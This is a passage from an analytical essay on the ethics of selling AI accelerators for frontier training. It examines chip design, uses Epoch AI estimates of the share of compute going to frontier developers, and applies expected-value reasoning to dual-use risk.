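A tonne of chlorine at a water-treatment works therefore becomes a chemical weapon if somebody means to release it over a town. In 2018, when inspectors were investigating the use of chlorine in an attack on Douma, in Syria, some people were confused because chlorine does not appear in the treaty's three schedules, which list chemicals for inspection and reporting. But the treaty says that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. According to The Trench, the negotiators left chlorine off partly because they did not expect it to return as a weapon, and partly because the volumes were too large to inspect.

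Neither test depends on the benign share. If an attacker used one tonne of chlorine, that tonne would be a chemical weapon even though more than 99.999998% of the year's chlorine went to benign uses.

The treaty is much stricter about chemicals that have hardly any use except as weapons. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* sets out the rules for transferring chemicals in Schedule 1, the most dangerous group. Only members of the treaty may exchange them, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. They must be for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and the total must not exceed one tonne. The treaty thus writes the presumption based on purpose into law. A trader in a near-pure weapon must justify even small amounts, while a chlorine manufacturer can do ordinary business under the broad permission for peaceful purposes.

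The purpose test would be hard to apply to AI chips. Unlike someone who releases chlorine over a town to hurt people, a frontier developer wants to make a useful product and would sincerely call its purpose peaceful and industrial. A rule against hostile purposes would not cover that developer's work, so a rule for chips would have to name the risky activity, such as training above a certain size.

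The quantity test would work better for chips than for chlorine. An attacker may need only a few cylinders of chlorine, about as many as a harmless customer might order, but few customers need as many accelerators as a frontier developer does.

### When the contrast with arms dealing weakens

The presumption in favour of a GPU seller is strongest when it sells ordinary products in ordinary amounts to people it knows nothing about. It weakens when the seller knows that a particular buyer is dangerous. A shopkeeper may sell kitchen knives to strangers, but not to a man who has just said he is going to stab his brother. A frontier developer is a harder case, since it makes no threats and may be taking considerable care. Still, some developers have said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, so their suppliers can't claim they were unaware of the danger. Those suppliers need some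 reason to believe that the developer can manage the danger.

The size of an order can also reveal its purpose. Neither playing games nor reading a hospital's scans requires fifty thousand accelerators. This inference can be wrong, because a cloud company may be buying for thousands of small customers, and a developer may want the chips to run finished models for its users. But the seller can ask, and if the buyer won't give a believable answer, the seller loses its best reason for assuming that the use is harmless. A fertiliser merchant would likewise be suspicious if someone with no farm ordered ten tonnes.

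The contrast is weakest when the seller makes the product to the buyer's specification. A frontier developer might tell a chip company how much memory its next training run needs, how the chips should connect and which calculations must run fastest, and the company might design a chip to match. Training frontier models would then be the chip's primary purpose in Forge's sense. The company could still truthfully say that, unlike a bomb-maker, it didn't design its product to hurt anyone. But it couldn't defend the sale by citing the uses of gamers and radiologists, because it didn't make this chip for them, so it would have to defend frontier training itself.

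## How general-purpose today's AI accelerators are

When Huang told his Stanford audience that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs, most of those chips must have been gaming cards and the graphics chips in ordinary computers. Frontier developers buy accelerators from the same company that run much of the same software, but over several generations engineers have removed or neglected features that gamers and scientists need, and added ones that AI developers need. Nvidia (2023) still advertises these accelerators as general-purpose, promising "a single accelerator for every compute workload" in a product brief for the H100.

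### Graphics

Nvidia (2022) writes in its H100 architecture paper that it built the chip mainly for AI, data analytics and high-performance computing (large scientific and engineering simulations), "but not graphics processing". Only two of the chip's 66 groups of cores, called texture processing clusters, can run the programs that draw a scene. This makes the H100 less useful to gamers and animation studios, though few of them would have bought one anyway.

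Gaming cards and data-centre accelerators can have similar numbers of ordinary cores, and AI developers pay for other parts of the chip. Clubic's *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* (2026) lists 21,760 of what Nvidia calls CUDA cores for the RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card. Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026) lists 20,480 for the B300, a data-centre accelerator from the same Blackwell generation.

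A comparison of the H100 with Rubin, Nvidia's accelerator for 2026, shows which parts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) gives Rubin's core count, and Nvidia's specification page gives its arithmetic speeds. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* gives its memory, and Signal Integrity Journal's *NVIDIA Kicks Off the Next Generation of AI With Rubin* gives the speed of its links to other chips. A teraflop is a trillion calculations a second, and all speeds are theoretical peaks.

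| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores | 16,896 | 28,672 | × 1.7 |
| 4-bit arithmetic for training (teraflops) | not supported | 35,000 | new |
| 8-bit arithmetic (teraflops) | 2,000 | 17,500 | × 8.8 |
| 64-bit arithmetic, native (teraflops) | 34 | 33 | × 1.0 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 288 | × 3.6 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 3 | 22 | × 7.3 |
| Link speed per chip (terabytes a second) | 0.9 | 3.6 | × 4.0 |

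In four years, Nvidia multiplied almost every chip specification that matters for neural networks. Only the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which traditional simulation depends on most, stayed the same.

### Rough arithmetic and exact arithmetic

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and with fewer bits it rounds more. One of the H100's 8-bit formats uses one bit for the sign, four for the scale and three for the digits. Three bits allow only eight values from 1 to 1.875, spaced 0.125 apart, so the chip stores 1.3 as 1.25. A 64-bit, or double-precision, number is accurate to about sixteen decimal digits.

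Neural networks tolerate this crude rounding well because each layer adds up thousands of products, so many of the small errors cancel, and the chip can keep the running total in a more exact format. 8-bit numbers take up half the space of 16-bit ones, and the chip processes them twice as fast. The H100 also has what Nvidia calls a transformer engine, which chooses between 8 and 16 bits for each layer. Nvidia says it designed this specifically for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

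Anyone who runs a neural network can gain from low precision, including a hospital with a small network, but someone simulating airflow over a wing usually can't. The simulation calculates the state of the air at each moment from its state the moment before, over a huge number of steps, so a small rounding error near the start can spoil the result.

Nvidia has been willing to sacrifice the performance these users need. Its B200 accelerator does 37 teraflops in double precision, by Hardwareluxx's figures (Clubic gives about 40 for that generation). The B300, the later "Ultra" version, does 1.25, a cut of 97%. That is roughly the same as a high-end gaming card and about an eighth of the 9.7 teraflops of the A100, from 2020. If a weather centre had replaced its A100s with B300s, its traditional forecasting programs would have run slower unless it could rewrite them.

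Nvidia put the double-precision hardware back with Rubin, but the balance has still shifted a long way toward low-precision arithmetic. In the time an A100 takes to do one native 64-bit calculation, it can do 32 at 16 bits, its fast format for training. An H100 can do about 59 at 8 bits, and Rubin can do roughly 1,060 at 4 bits. A 4-bit calculation is much less work than a 64-bit one, so these ratios exaggerate the change, but they do show what the engineers were working on. Even the machine that Nvidia (2026) announced in June as a supercomputer for science has this imbalance. A rack of up to 144 chips offers more than 7,000 petaflops for AI and 5 petaflops in native double precision.

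Nvidia's answer is that the AI hardware can imitate exact arithmetic. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах* describes the method, which resembles long multiplication at school. Suppose a machine can only multiply two-digit numbers, and you need 1,234 × 5,678. Split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four small products are 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652, and adding them with the right number of zeros gives

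672 × 10,000 + (936 + 1,904) × 100 + 2,652 = 7,006,652,

which is exactly right. Nvidia's software does something similar with 64-bit numbers, and on one of its Blackwell cards, which has little native double precision, large matrix multiplications ran 23 times faster that way. For Rubin, the company claims up to 200 teraflops by this route.

This recovers some of the lost generality. But the trick works for multiplying full matrices, and many simulations spend much of their time on other things, such as fetching scattered numbers from memory. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, says nothing yet replaces native double precision. It has an interest in saying so, since its MI430X, which Clubic expects in 2027, should do 288 teraflops natively. Still, Oak Ridge National Laboratory has chosen the MI430X for its next big machine, as has the project building France's first exascale computer, which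 suggests that some scientists do want the native double precision that Nvidia no longer emphasises in its mainstream chips.

### Memory and links

Both accelerators in the table use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, so it fits on an H100 but not on an RTX 5090, which has 32. To produce each fragment of a word for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes. An H100 can do that about 43 times a second (3,000 ÷ 70), and Rubin about 314 times. So fast memory helps people who run finished models at least as much as people who train them. It also helps simulation, where the processor often sits idle waiting for data. Gamers would benefit too, but not enough to justify the price.

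The links between chips are a better sign of how general-purpose the chips are. In training, many chips work on different pieces of text at once, and after every step they must combine their proposed changes to the weights before any can continue. Slow links leave thousands of expensive chips idle. Nvidia's NVLink gives each H100 seven times the bandwidth of a server's standard connection, and special switches can use it to join up to 256 H100s. The RTX 5090 has no NVLink.

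For the H100's launch, Nvidia (2022) published an article for developers with projected speeds for several jobs and the number of chips each used. Genomics used eight chips, climate modelling used about a thousand, and training a language model on the scale of GPT-3 used up to about 16,000. Most users don't need links for thousands of chips, climate modellers need them at a moderate scale, and frontier developers can't do without them. If any single feature marks a product as suited to frontier training, it is probably the ability to link thousands of chips.

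Companies that run the largest models for the public also want fast links, because those models no longer fit on one chip. The H100 comes in more than one version. Nvidia recommends the PCIe card, which is cheaper to run, for jobs that need one or two chips at a time, such as running finished models, and the SXM version for jobs that spread across many. Two customers can therefore buy the same processor in packages made for different purposes, so a seller who wants to know what it has designed must look at the whole system. Nvidia's page about the Rubin platform likewise treats the data centre, "not the chip", as the unit of computing.

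### Custom chips

Nvidia's accelerators descend from graphics cards, but Google designed its TPUs (tensor processing units) from the start for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Google trains its Gemini models on them and rents them to outside customers. In April 2026 it announced the eighth generation in two versions, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. A company that makes separate chips for training and inference can hardly defend the training chip by pointing to the people who use the inference chip.

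Amazon's Trainium is named after training, but Amazon's customers also run finished models on it. Anthropic trains models on Trainium, and its engineers have worked with Amazon's chip designers on later generations. OpenAI went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would design its own accelerators and that the chip company Broadcom would help develop and deploy them. These chips still do general matrix arithmetic, so someone could use them to study proteins. But a laboratory that specifies a chip for its own work gives little weight to other people's possible uses.

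### A chip for scientists and a partnership with Anthropic

The last section imagined a frontier developer telling a chip company what its next chip should do, which is no longer very hypothetical. In its quarterly results of 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported that it is working with Anthropic to optimise future architectures for Anthropic's workloads. A year earlier, Nvidia (2025) announced that Anthropic would run on its hardware for the first time, starting with one gigawatt of capacity. By Nvidia's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubin chips, so a gigawatt would be roughly 400,000 chips if all were Rubins.

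If Nvidia adds a feature because Anthropic asked for it, Nvidia can't claim that, in adding it, it merely made a general-purpose good that an AI developer happened to find useful. Still, Anthropic's workloads include answering its customers' questions as well as training, and Nvidia may spend most of the effort on making those answers cheaper. Other customers will presumably be able to buy the resulting chips. The partnership also doesn't contradict Amodei's objection at Davos, which was to sales to China.

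In the same results, Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a separate GPU for simulation and data analysis, whose users the AI chips have served less well. It is due in 2028. According to Tom's Hardware, it will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, against Rubin's 28,672, though Nvidia hasn't disclosed the new chip's memory or double-precision speed. Hardwareluxx adds that it will have special hardware for fetching scattered data, the part of simulation that emulation on AI hardware helps least.

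A company that sells one chip for both simulation and AI can argue that withholding it from AI developers would also withhold it from climate researchers. That argument is weaker once scientists have their own chip, because the company then has to explain why the researchers can't use Rubin HPC instead. It may have a good explanation, because many scientists now train neural networks alongside their simulations and want ordinary Rubins for that. Rubin HPC also won't be available until 2028.

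Scientific computing isn't always peaceful, either. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory* explains that one of the planned Rubin machines, Mission, will help maintain the American nuclear stockpile by simulating weapons the United States no longer tests. Huang was right that a GPU isn't a bomb, but some of the customers who most want high-precision arithmetic maintain nuclear weapons.

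### AI is wider than frontier training

So far, the hardware looks bad for a seller that cites gaming as a benign use, and only somewhat better for one that cites traditional simulation. But a chip company can make a strong argument that a chip specialised for AI is not necessarily specialised for frontier training. Models that read scans, forecast rain and predict the shapes of proteins all use the same multiplications. Google DeepMind trained both AlphaFold 2, its protein-structure model, and GraphCast, its weather model, on TPUs, which resemble gaming chips less than any other chip described here. Low precision, which hurts traditional weather simulations, can help a neural network that learns to forecast the weather from past records.

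Scientists are moving toward combining simulation with AI. The US Department of Energy is building a Rubin supercomputer called Doudna that will both run simulations and train models, for fields including drug discovery, fusion and astronomy, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (2026). Some researchers train a *surrogate model*, a neural network that learns to approximate a slow simulation and runs much faster. The H100 has instructions for comparing DNA and protein sequences, which frontier developers did not particularly need. Nvidia says the instructions make one standard method up to seven times faster than on the A100. An H100's owner can also divide it into up to seven isolated parts for customers with small jobs.

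Most of the recent design effort may have gone into inference (running finished models) rather than training. Nvidia describes Rubin to developers as a chip for AI agents, programs that work through long tasks by running a model again and again. Jon Peddie Research also considers it designed for nonstop inference. Nvidia has also brought in separate inference hardware from another chip company, Groq. GamesBeat's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin opens Agentic AI frontier* describes racks of 256 Groq processors that work alongside Rubins to produce text quickly. Huang told Stratechery in March 2026 that he wanted this speed for his own software engineers, who all use coding agents.

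I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, and it corrects critics who treat every AI chip as a training chip. But inference and frontier training partly overlap. When developers reward a model for solving problems, producing its many thousands of attempts is inference, so hardware that makes models answer faster can also speed up this part of training. The protein and weather models are also smaller than frontier models. GraphCast was trained on 32 TPUs, which is a good reason to sell researchers accelerators in similar numbers but little evidence of what a system of a hundred thousand is designed for.

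### From gaming card to co-designed system

The design premise in the benign-use defence combines two claims. One is that the makers didn't design the product to hurt anyone. This is true of every chip in this section. The other is that they designed it for a wide range of users, of whom frontier developers are only some, and this becomes less true by degrees. (Export rules draw their own lines between chips, mostly by performance.)

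1. A gaming card such as the RTX 5090 keeps the whole premise. Its maker designed it mainly for games, and someone who trains a small neural network on it is taking advantage of a happy coincidence.

2. With a scientific accelerator such as the MI430X or Rubin HPC, most of the premise survives. The designers gave up speed in AI, or at least spent effort elsewhere, to serve chemists and engineers. Some buyers will use it for weapons research, which is a reason to ask who they are.

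3. A broad data-centre accelerator such as the H100, the B200 or Rubin keeps perhaps half. Nvidia designed these chips for simulation as well as AI, and for running models as well as training them. But frontier training was among the purposes from the beginning, so the company can say "we made it for many things" and can't say "we didn't make it for that".

4. With an accelerator for AI alone, such as the B300 or a TPU, gamers and most traditional simulators drop out of the argument. The maker can still cite hospitals, protein researchers and the public who use finished models. How much this helps depends on the version. An inference chip such as the TPU 8i leans away from training, while the 8t leans towards it, and a few dozen chips are easier to defend this way than a building full of them joined by fast links.

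5. A system that a company designs with or for a frontier developer, around that developer's training, keeps almost none of the claim to generality, which leaves its maker having to defend the training itself.

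## What share of AI chips goes to frontier training

A chip designed for many uses may still be used for only one, so design alone doesn't tell us where the chips go. The share that goes to frontier training also depends on whether we count owners or computing capacity. Frontier developers are a tiny fraction of GPU owners, but their final training runs use perhaps 2% of the world's AI computing capacity, all their research and training uses about a fifth, and all their activities together use about two-fifths.

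### Owners and dollars

Huang's figure of a billion, which Tom's Hardware quoted, is a count of people. On that count, the five largest frontier developers are five customers in a billion. The figure is a round number from a lecture, but the developers' share would still be tiny if the true number were half that, or if every AI start-up in the world were added to the five.

Measuring by revenue gives a very different picture. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion, or 93%, came from data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* gives the full split. "Hyperscale" customers are the companies that run the largest data centres.

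| Nvidia's customers | Revenue ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 60.1 | 52% |
| AI clouds, industry and other enterprises | 47.5 | 41% |
| Edge computing (everything outside data centres) | 8.2 | 7% |

Gaming cards have to fit into the last row. Nvidia also divides its revenue into two segments, and there the Graphics segment earned $9.8 billion. Either way, gamers now provide less than a tenth of the company's income. Data centres brought in about 90% a year earlier and 92.5% in the summer quarter, going by the results that Nvidia (2026) published in August. (One quarter's sales understate the gamers somewhat, since many of them are still using cards they bought years ago.)

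Nvidia's revenue shows who pays for its chips, but the buyer is often not the user. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and they rent much of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so most of what they spend on chips reaches Nvidia through other companies. Nvidia's revenue also excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which some frontier developers use heavily.

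Nvidia has some idea who uses the chips its customers buy. Its annual report mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies this company as very likely OpenAI. Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia is providing $105 billion in credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases.

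### Counting computing capacity

To find out who uses the chips, Epoch AI estimates capacity in H100-equivalents. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines this unit as the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do each second, divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and a Rubin would count as nearly nine based on the speeds given earlier. The unit doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so two fleets with the same score can perform quite differently.

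Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) first uses sales to estimate how much AI hardware was operating at the end of 2025. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but some were still in transit or waiting to be installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company, had said that installation took it about three months. If that delay was typical, about 16 million were operating, or about 12 million if the usual delay was six months.

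OpenAI is the only one of the largest developers to have published its capacity over time. It reported this as electrical power, with 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts into H100 equivalents. An H100 with its share of the server and network draws about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million of them. A newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so an all-GB200 fleet would be worth 2.3 million H100s. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled what Nvidia was selling at the time, and estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. As a check, Epoch also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, and got 1.6 million.

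In May, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for 20% to 30% of operating capacity, and that the five largest developers probably accounted for under half. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives firmer estimates for all five. The last column shows each median divided by 16 million.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world |
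|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.13 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the world's capacity. If only 12 million were operating, the share would be 51%. That is probably too high, because slow installation would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta. So the share is still probably under half, though not by a huge margin.

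Some of these numbers are better than others. Anthropic's rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. Google's involves a good deal of guessing. Epoch thinks Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, and Google's finance chief had said that around half of its capacity served its cloud business. Epoch then guesses that DeepMind's models took 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind took 57% of the other half, which gives

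0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

or about 1.6 million. DeepMind's true share could plausibly be a third or two-thirds.

The list also leaves out Chinese developers, but they would add little. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says leading Chinese laboratories have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, except ByteDance, which has far more. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, 200 megawatts is about 1% of the world total.

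That leaves about 60% of capacity for everyone else. Epoch suggests that some of it goes to smaller language-model companies and people running open models, and the rest to image and sound generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems, which choose what users see next. It doesn't break the remainder down, so we can't tell how much goes to medicine or science. Epoch's median guess is that a little under half of Meta's working fleet serves its core business, mostly by choosing posts and advertisements, and that this alone uses about 5% of the world's AI capacity. Meta credits its recommender systems with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend watching videos on Instagram. This use may well be benign, but it is very different from reading hospital scans.

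### How little goes to final runs

Developers use their chips for much more than the final training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies, using "R&D compute" to mean all computing for research and training.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
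| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI's total comes from documents that it showed investors and that journalists saw, and it relies partly on projections for the last months of the year. In all three cases Epoch estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive of OpenAI's models in this period, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly rent. Its low estimates were 40,000 H100s, 90 days and $1.50 an hour:

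40,000 × 90 × 24 × $1.50 = about $130 million

Its high estimates of 100,000 chips, 165 days and $3 per chip-hour would give about $1.2 billion. These extremes are unlikely to occur together, but they show how wide the uncertainty is.

Without one family of video models, MiniMax's higher share falls to about 12%. The other 80% or 90% of the spending went on experiments at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. These percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the computation would be somewhat higher, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

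Patel's account of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, points the same way. He says that its pre-training used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. If Anthropic had had 1.4 gigawatts all year, which is Epoch's figure for the end of 2025, that would be

(200 × 2) ÷ (1,400 × 12) = 2.4%

of a year's capacity, not counting the later stages of training. He was speaking from memory on a podcast, and Anthropic's fleet was growing quickly, so this is a rough check at best.

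### From world capacity to final runs

These estimates can be put together into one calculation for the end of 2025. It needs five assumptions:

1. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide.
2. The five developers used 6.13 million of them, the sum of Epoch's medians.
3. They devoted half of that capacity to research and training. This was roughly OpenAI's split in 2025, and here it stands in for all five.
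4. Final runs took 10% of the research and training half. This was OpenAI's share in 2024, rounded up, and it again stands in for everyone.
5. Spending is a fair guide to capacity, so that 10% of the money means 10% of the chips.

Research and training then used 6.13 × 0.5 = 3.06 million H100-equivalents, and final runs used 3.06 × 0.1 = 0.31 million. A broader count could also include the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch thinks these could equal up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, or another 0.44 million.

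| What counts | Million H100-equivalents | Share if 16 million operate | Share if 12 million operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs only | 0.31 | 2% | 3% |
| All research and training at the five | 3.06 | 19% | 26% |
| Everything the five use | 6.13 | 38% | 51% |
| The same, plus Microsoft's copies of OpenAI's models | 6.56 | 41% | 55% |

The third and fourth assumptions are the weakest. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, a 60:40 split. If all five were like Anthropic, research and training would take 23% of the world's capacity instead of 19%. If all five were like MiniMax, final runs would take about 4% instead of 2%. The choice of row still affects the result more than any plausible change to these inputs.

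Even the smallest share in the table, the 2% that went to final training runs, is a lot of chips. At the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents for all its work. Two years later, that 2% amounted to three times as many.

### Experiments, practice and the blurred line with inference

A chip company that wanted to play down its role could cite the top row and say that 98% of AI capacity does something other than train frontier models. That figure counts only final training runs and leaves out the experiments developers need to decide what the final run should be. The final run takes only about a tenth of the capacity needed for the experiments and the run together.

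Experiments may matter more at the frontier than elsewhere. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders can learn from them what works, and so spend more of its budget on final runs and less on experiments. MiniMax's figures fit this idea but Z.ai's don't, and three companies are too few to settle it. If the idea is right, experiments are especially hard for the leading developer to do without. If frontier training carries a catastrophic risk, the leading developer is also a natural place to look for it.

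R&D compute includes work that has little to do with the frontier, such as video generators, or that makes AI safer, so the 19% is probably too high as an estimate of frontier training at these five companies. Epoch admits that it has no definition separating frontier uses from others. The figure also leaves out frontier work anywhere else.

The total should also include reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Most of its computing counts as inference because it goes into the model's attempts, but nobody outside the company reads the answers, and the result is a more capable model.

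Other work is harder to classify because it uses inference to support training, as when a model writes text that will train its successor or code for the researchers building that successor. Patel expects developers to give customers a smaller share of their computing over time, and says of the rest, "Most of it will go to forward passes for training." A forward pass runs an input through the network once, the same operation used to answer a user's question.

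This makes claims about inference hard to interpret. *Inference is Accelerating* (Vickery and Sarracino, 2026) says that inference takes about two-thirds of all AI computing, up from a third in 2023. Vickery and Sarracino work for an investment firm, and the figure may or may not be sound. Even if it is, a seller would have to subtract the inference that happens inside training before using the figure to show what share of its chips serves the public.

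A developer can also switch the chips it controls from one job to another. If OpenAI decided to train a bigger model next month, it could take capacity away from its chatbot, though this would mean slower answers or lost sales. It can't do this with the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, because Microsoft controls those. So 38% is a better guide than 19% to what developers *could* train with the chips they already have.

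### The laboratories' share is rising

Epoch estimates that the same five developers had a total of about 1.46 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. A year later they had 6.13 million, 4.2 times as many, while world capacity roughly tripled. On these figures, their share rose from about 27% to 38%. The 2024 estimates are very uncertain, particularly for Google and Meta, but OpenAI's own power figures also show it growing faster than the industry.

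Patel expects larger increases ahead. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic alone are getting about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026, and that signed contracts will give them 40% to 50% of next year's. Because new chips do much more computing per watt than old ones, he expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable AI computing by late 2028. Epoch's May article gives a slower example, in which the two start with 20% of the world's capacity and grow a third faster than the total every year. They would then have 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five.

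Either path could fail. Patel says the two companies would have to outbid everyone else to get that far, paying perhaps $25 million to $50 million a year per megawatt when the usual price is $10 million to $15 million. He also mentions local bans on data centres and OpenAI's decision to stop some training for two weeks. Epoch points out that the industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres, so it can't keep growing at this rate unless AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

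The compute used in final training runs can fall while the total used to develop frontier models rises, so measuring only final runs can make frontier training appear to be shrinking. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

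### Matching the count to the question

Huang's figure of a billion is relevant to some questions, such as whether to ban GPUs altogether, because a ban would affect everyone who owns and enjoys them. It also supports a claim of ignorance from a shop that sells graphics cards to strangers, but not from a company whose customers order accelerators by the ten thousand.

Nvidia gets 93% of its revenue from data centres, which gives it a strong reason to believe that whatever happens in them is safe, so we should give its opinion on that subject less weight. But the 93% would overstate the share of risky use, because data centres are also used for work such as weather forecasting and protein folding.

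Capacity, with experiments and reinforcement learning included, is the best of these measures of how much chip makers contribute to frontier training. It suggests that around a fifth of the world's AI chips were used for this at the end of 2025, and the share is probably higher now. Adding gaming cards to the total, as a defender of the industry might want to do because they are numerous and also do arithmetic, would lower the percentage without reducing the computing that goes into a single frontier model, so the lower figure would be a poor measure of what suppliers contribute to training.

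The 2% figure can be used to roughly estimate how much capacity a rule would affect if it applied only to final training runs, and so how much other work could continue undisturbed. Whether any share is small enough to excuse the seller depends on how one weighs a rare disaster against common benefits, and choosing a different denominator can't settle that.

World averages are also little help in judging a particular order. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI filled its Colossus 1 data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Epoch assumes that xAI used all of them until May 2026, when the owner agreed to rent the whole building to Anthropic. The chips went from one frontier developer to another, and the hospitals and gamers who dominate the other counts never used them.

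## Whether many benign uses can outweigh one catastrophic use

A chip seller can admit that frontier training takes a large share of AI capacity and still claim that the other uses do enough good to outweigh the danger. A standard way to test this claim in philosophy is to weight each benefit and harm by its probability and add them up. The share of uses that are benign has little effect on the result, and it has no effect if the seller could refuse the risky buyer and still serve everyone else.

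### Douglas's five steps

Douglas, who defined the dual-use problem, also proposed a way of dealing with it, which he calls the expected-value procedure:

1. List the possible outcomes of each course of action.
2. Combine the outcomes into possible states of the world.
3. Put a value and a probability on each state.
4. Multiply each state's value by its probability, and add up the results for each course of action.
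5. Choose the course of action with the highest total.

Douglas tests this on an invented case in which a scientist could look for a way to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The results might help someone develop a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, help terrorists kill 100,000 people, or do both. He assumes that the vaccine has a 50% chance and the attack a 5% chance, and that the two are independent.

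| State of the world | Value (lives) | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 5,000 | 0.475 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | −100,000 | 0.025 | −2,500 |
| Both | −95,000 | 0.025 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Total | | | −2,500 |

In this example, the good use is ten times as likely as the bad one, so the scientist could truthfully say that people would probably put her results to good use. She still shouldn't start the project, because the total would be lower than the total of zero if she leaves it alone.

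### A million chips

Suppose a company sells a million chips and 99% of them go to benign uses. Each benign chip gives the people it serves 10 more units of benefit than what they would have used otherwise, and a catastrophe would do 10 billion units of harm. These units are notional, since nobody has measured either quantity. The risky 1% may also do some good, but that needs a separate argument, so we count it as zero for now.

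The benign chips are worth 1,000,000 × 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 million units. If *p* is the probability that the sales lead to the catastrophe, the company breaks even when

*p* × 10 billion = 9.9 million

which makes *p* 0.00099, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that only half the chips go to benign uses. They are worth 5 million units, and the break-even probability is 0.05%. Halving the benign share has only halved the risk that the company may run.

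The cost of the catastrophe makes far more difference.

| Cost of the catastrophe (units) | Break-even probability, 99% benign | Break-even probability, 50% benign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.99% | 0.5% |
| 10 billion | 0.099% | 0.05% |
| 1 trillion | 0.00099% | 0.0005% |

The two columns differ by a factor of two, while the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of a thousand. People disagree at least as much about the probability. Someone who finds talk of AI catastrophe silly might say one in ten million, and someone frightened by it might say one in a hundred. Proving that the benign share is 99% rather than 50% would do almost nothing to settle their disagreement.

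A lower benign share could also raise the probability of catastrophe, because 500,000 chips would go to the risky use instead of 10,000, and that might matter a great deal. But the danger then comes from the number of chips sold for the risky use, and a company, like the rifle dealer earlier, can raise its benign share without selling fewer of those.

### Objections and unknowns

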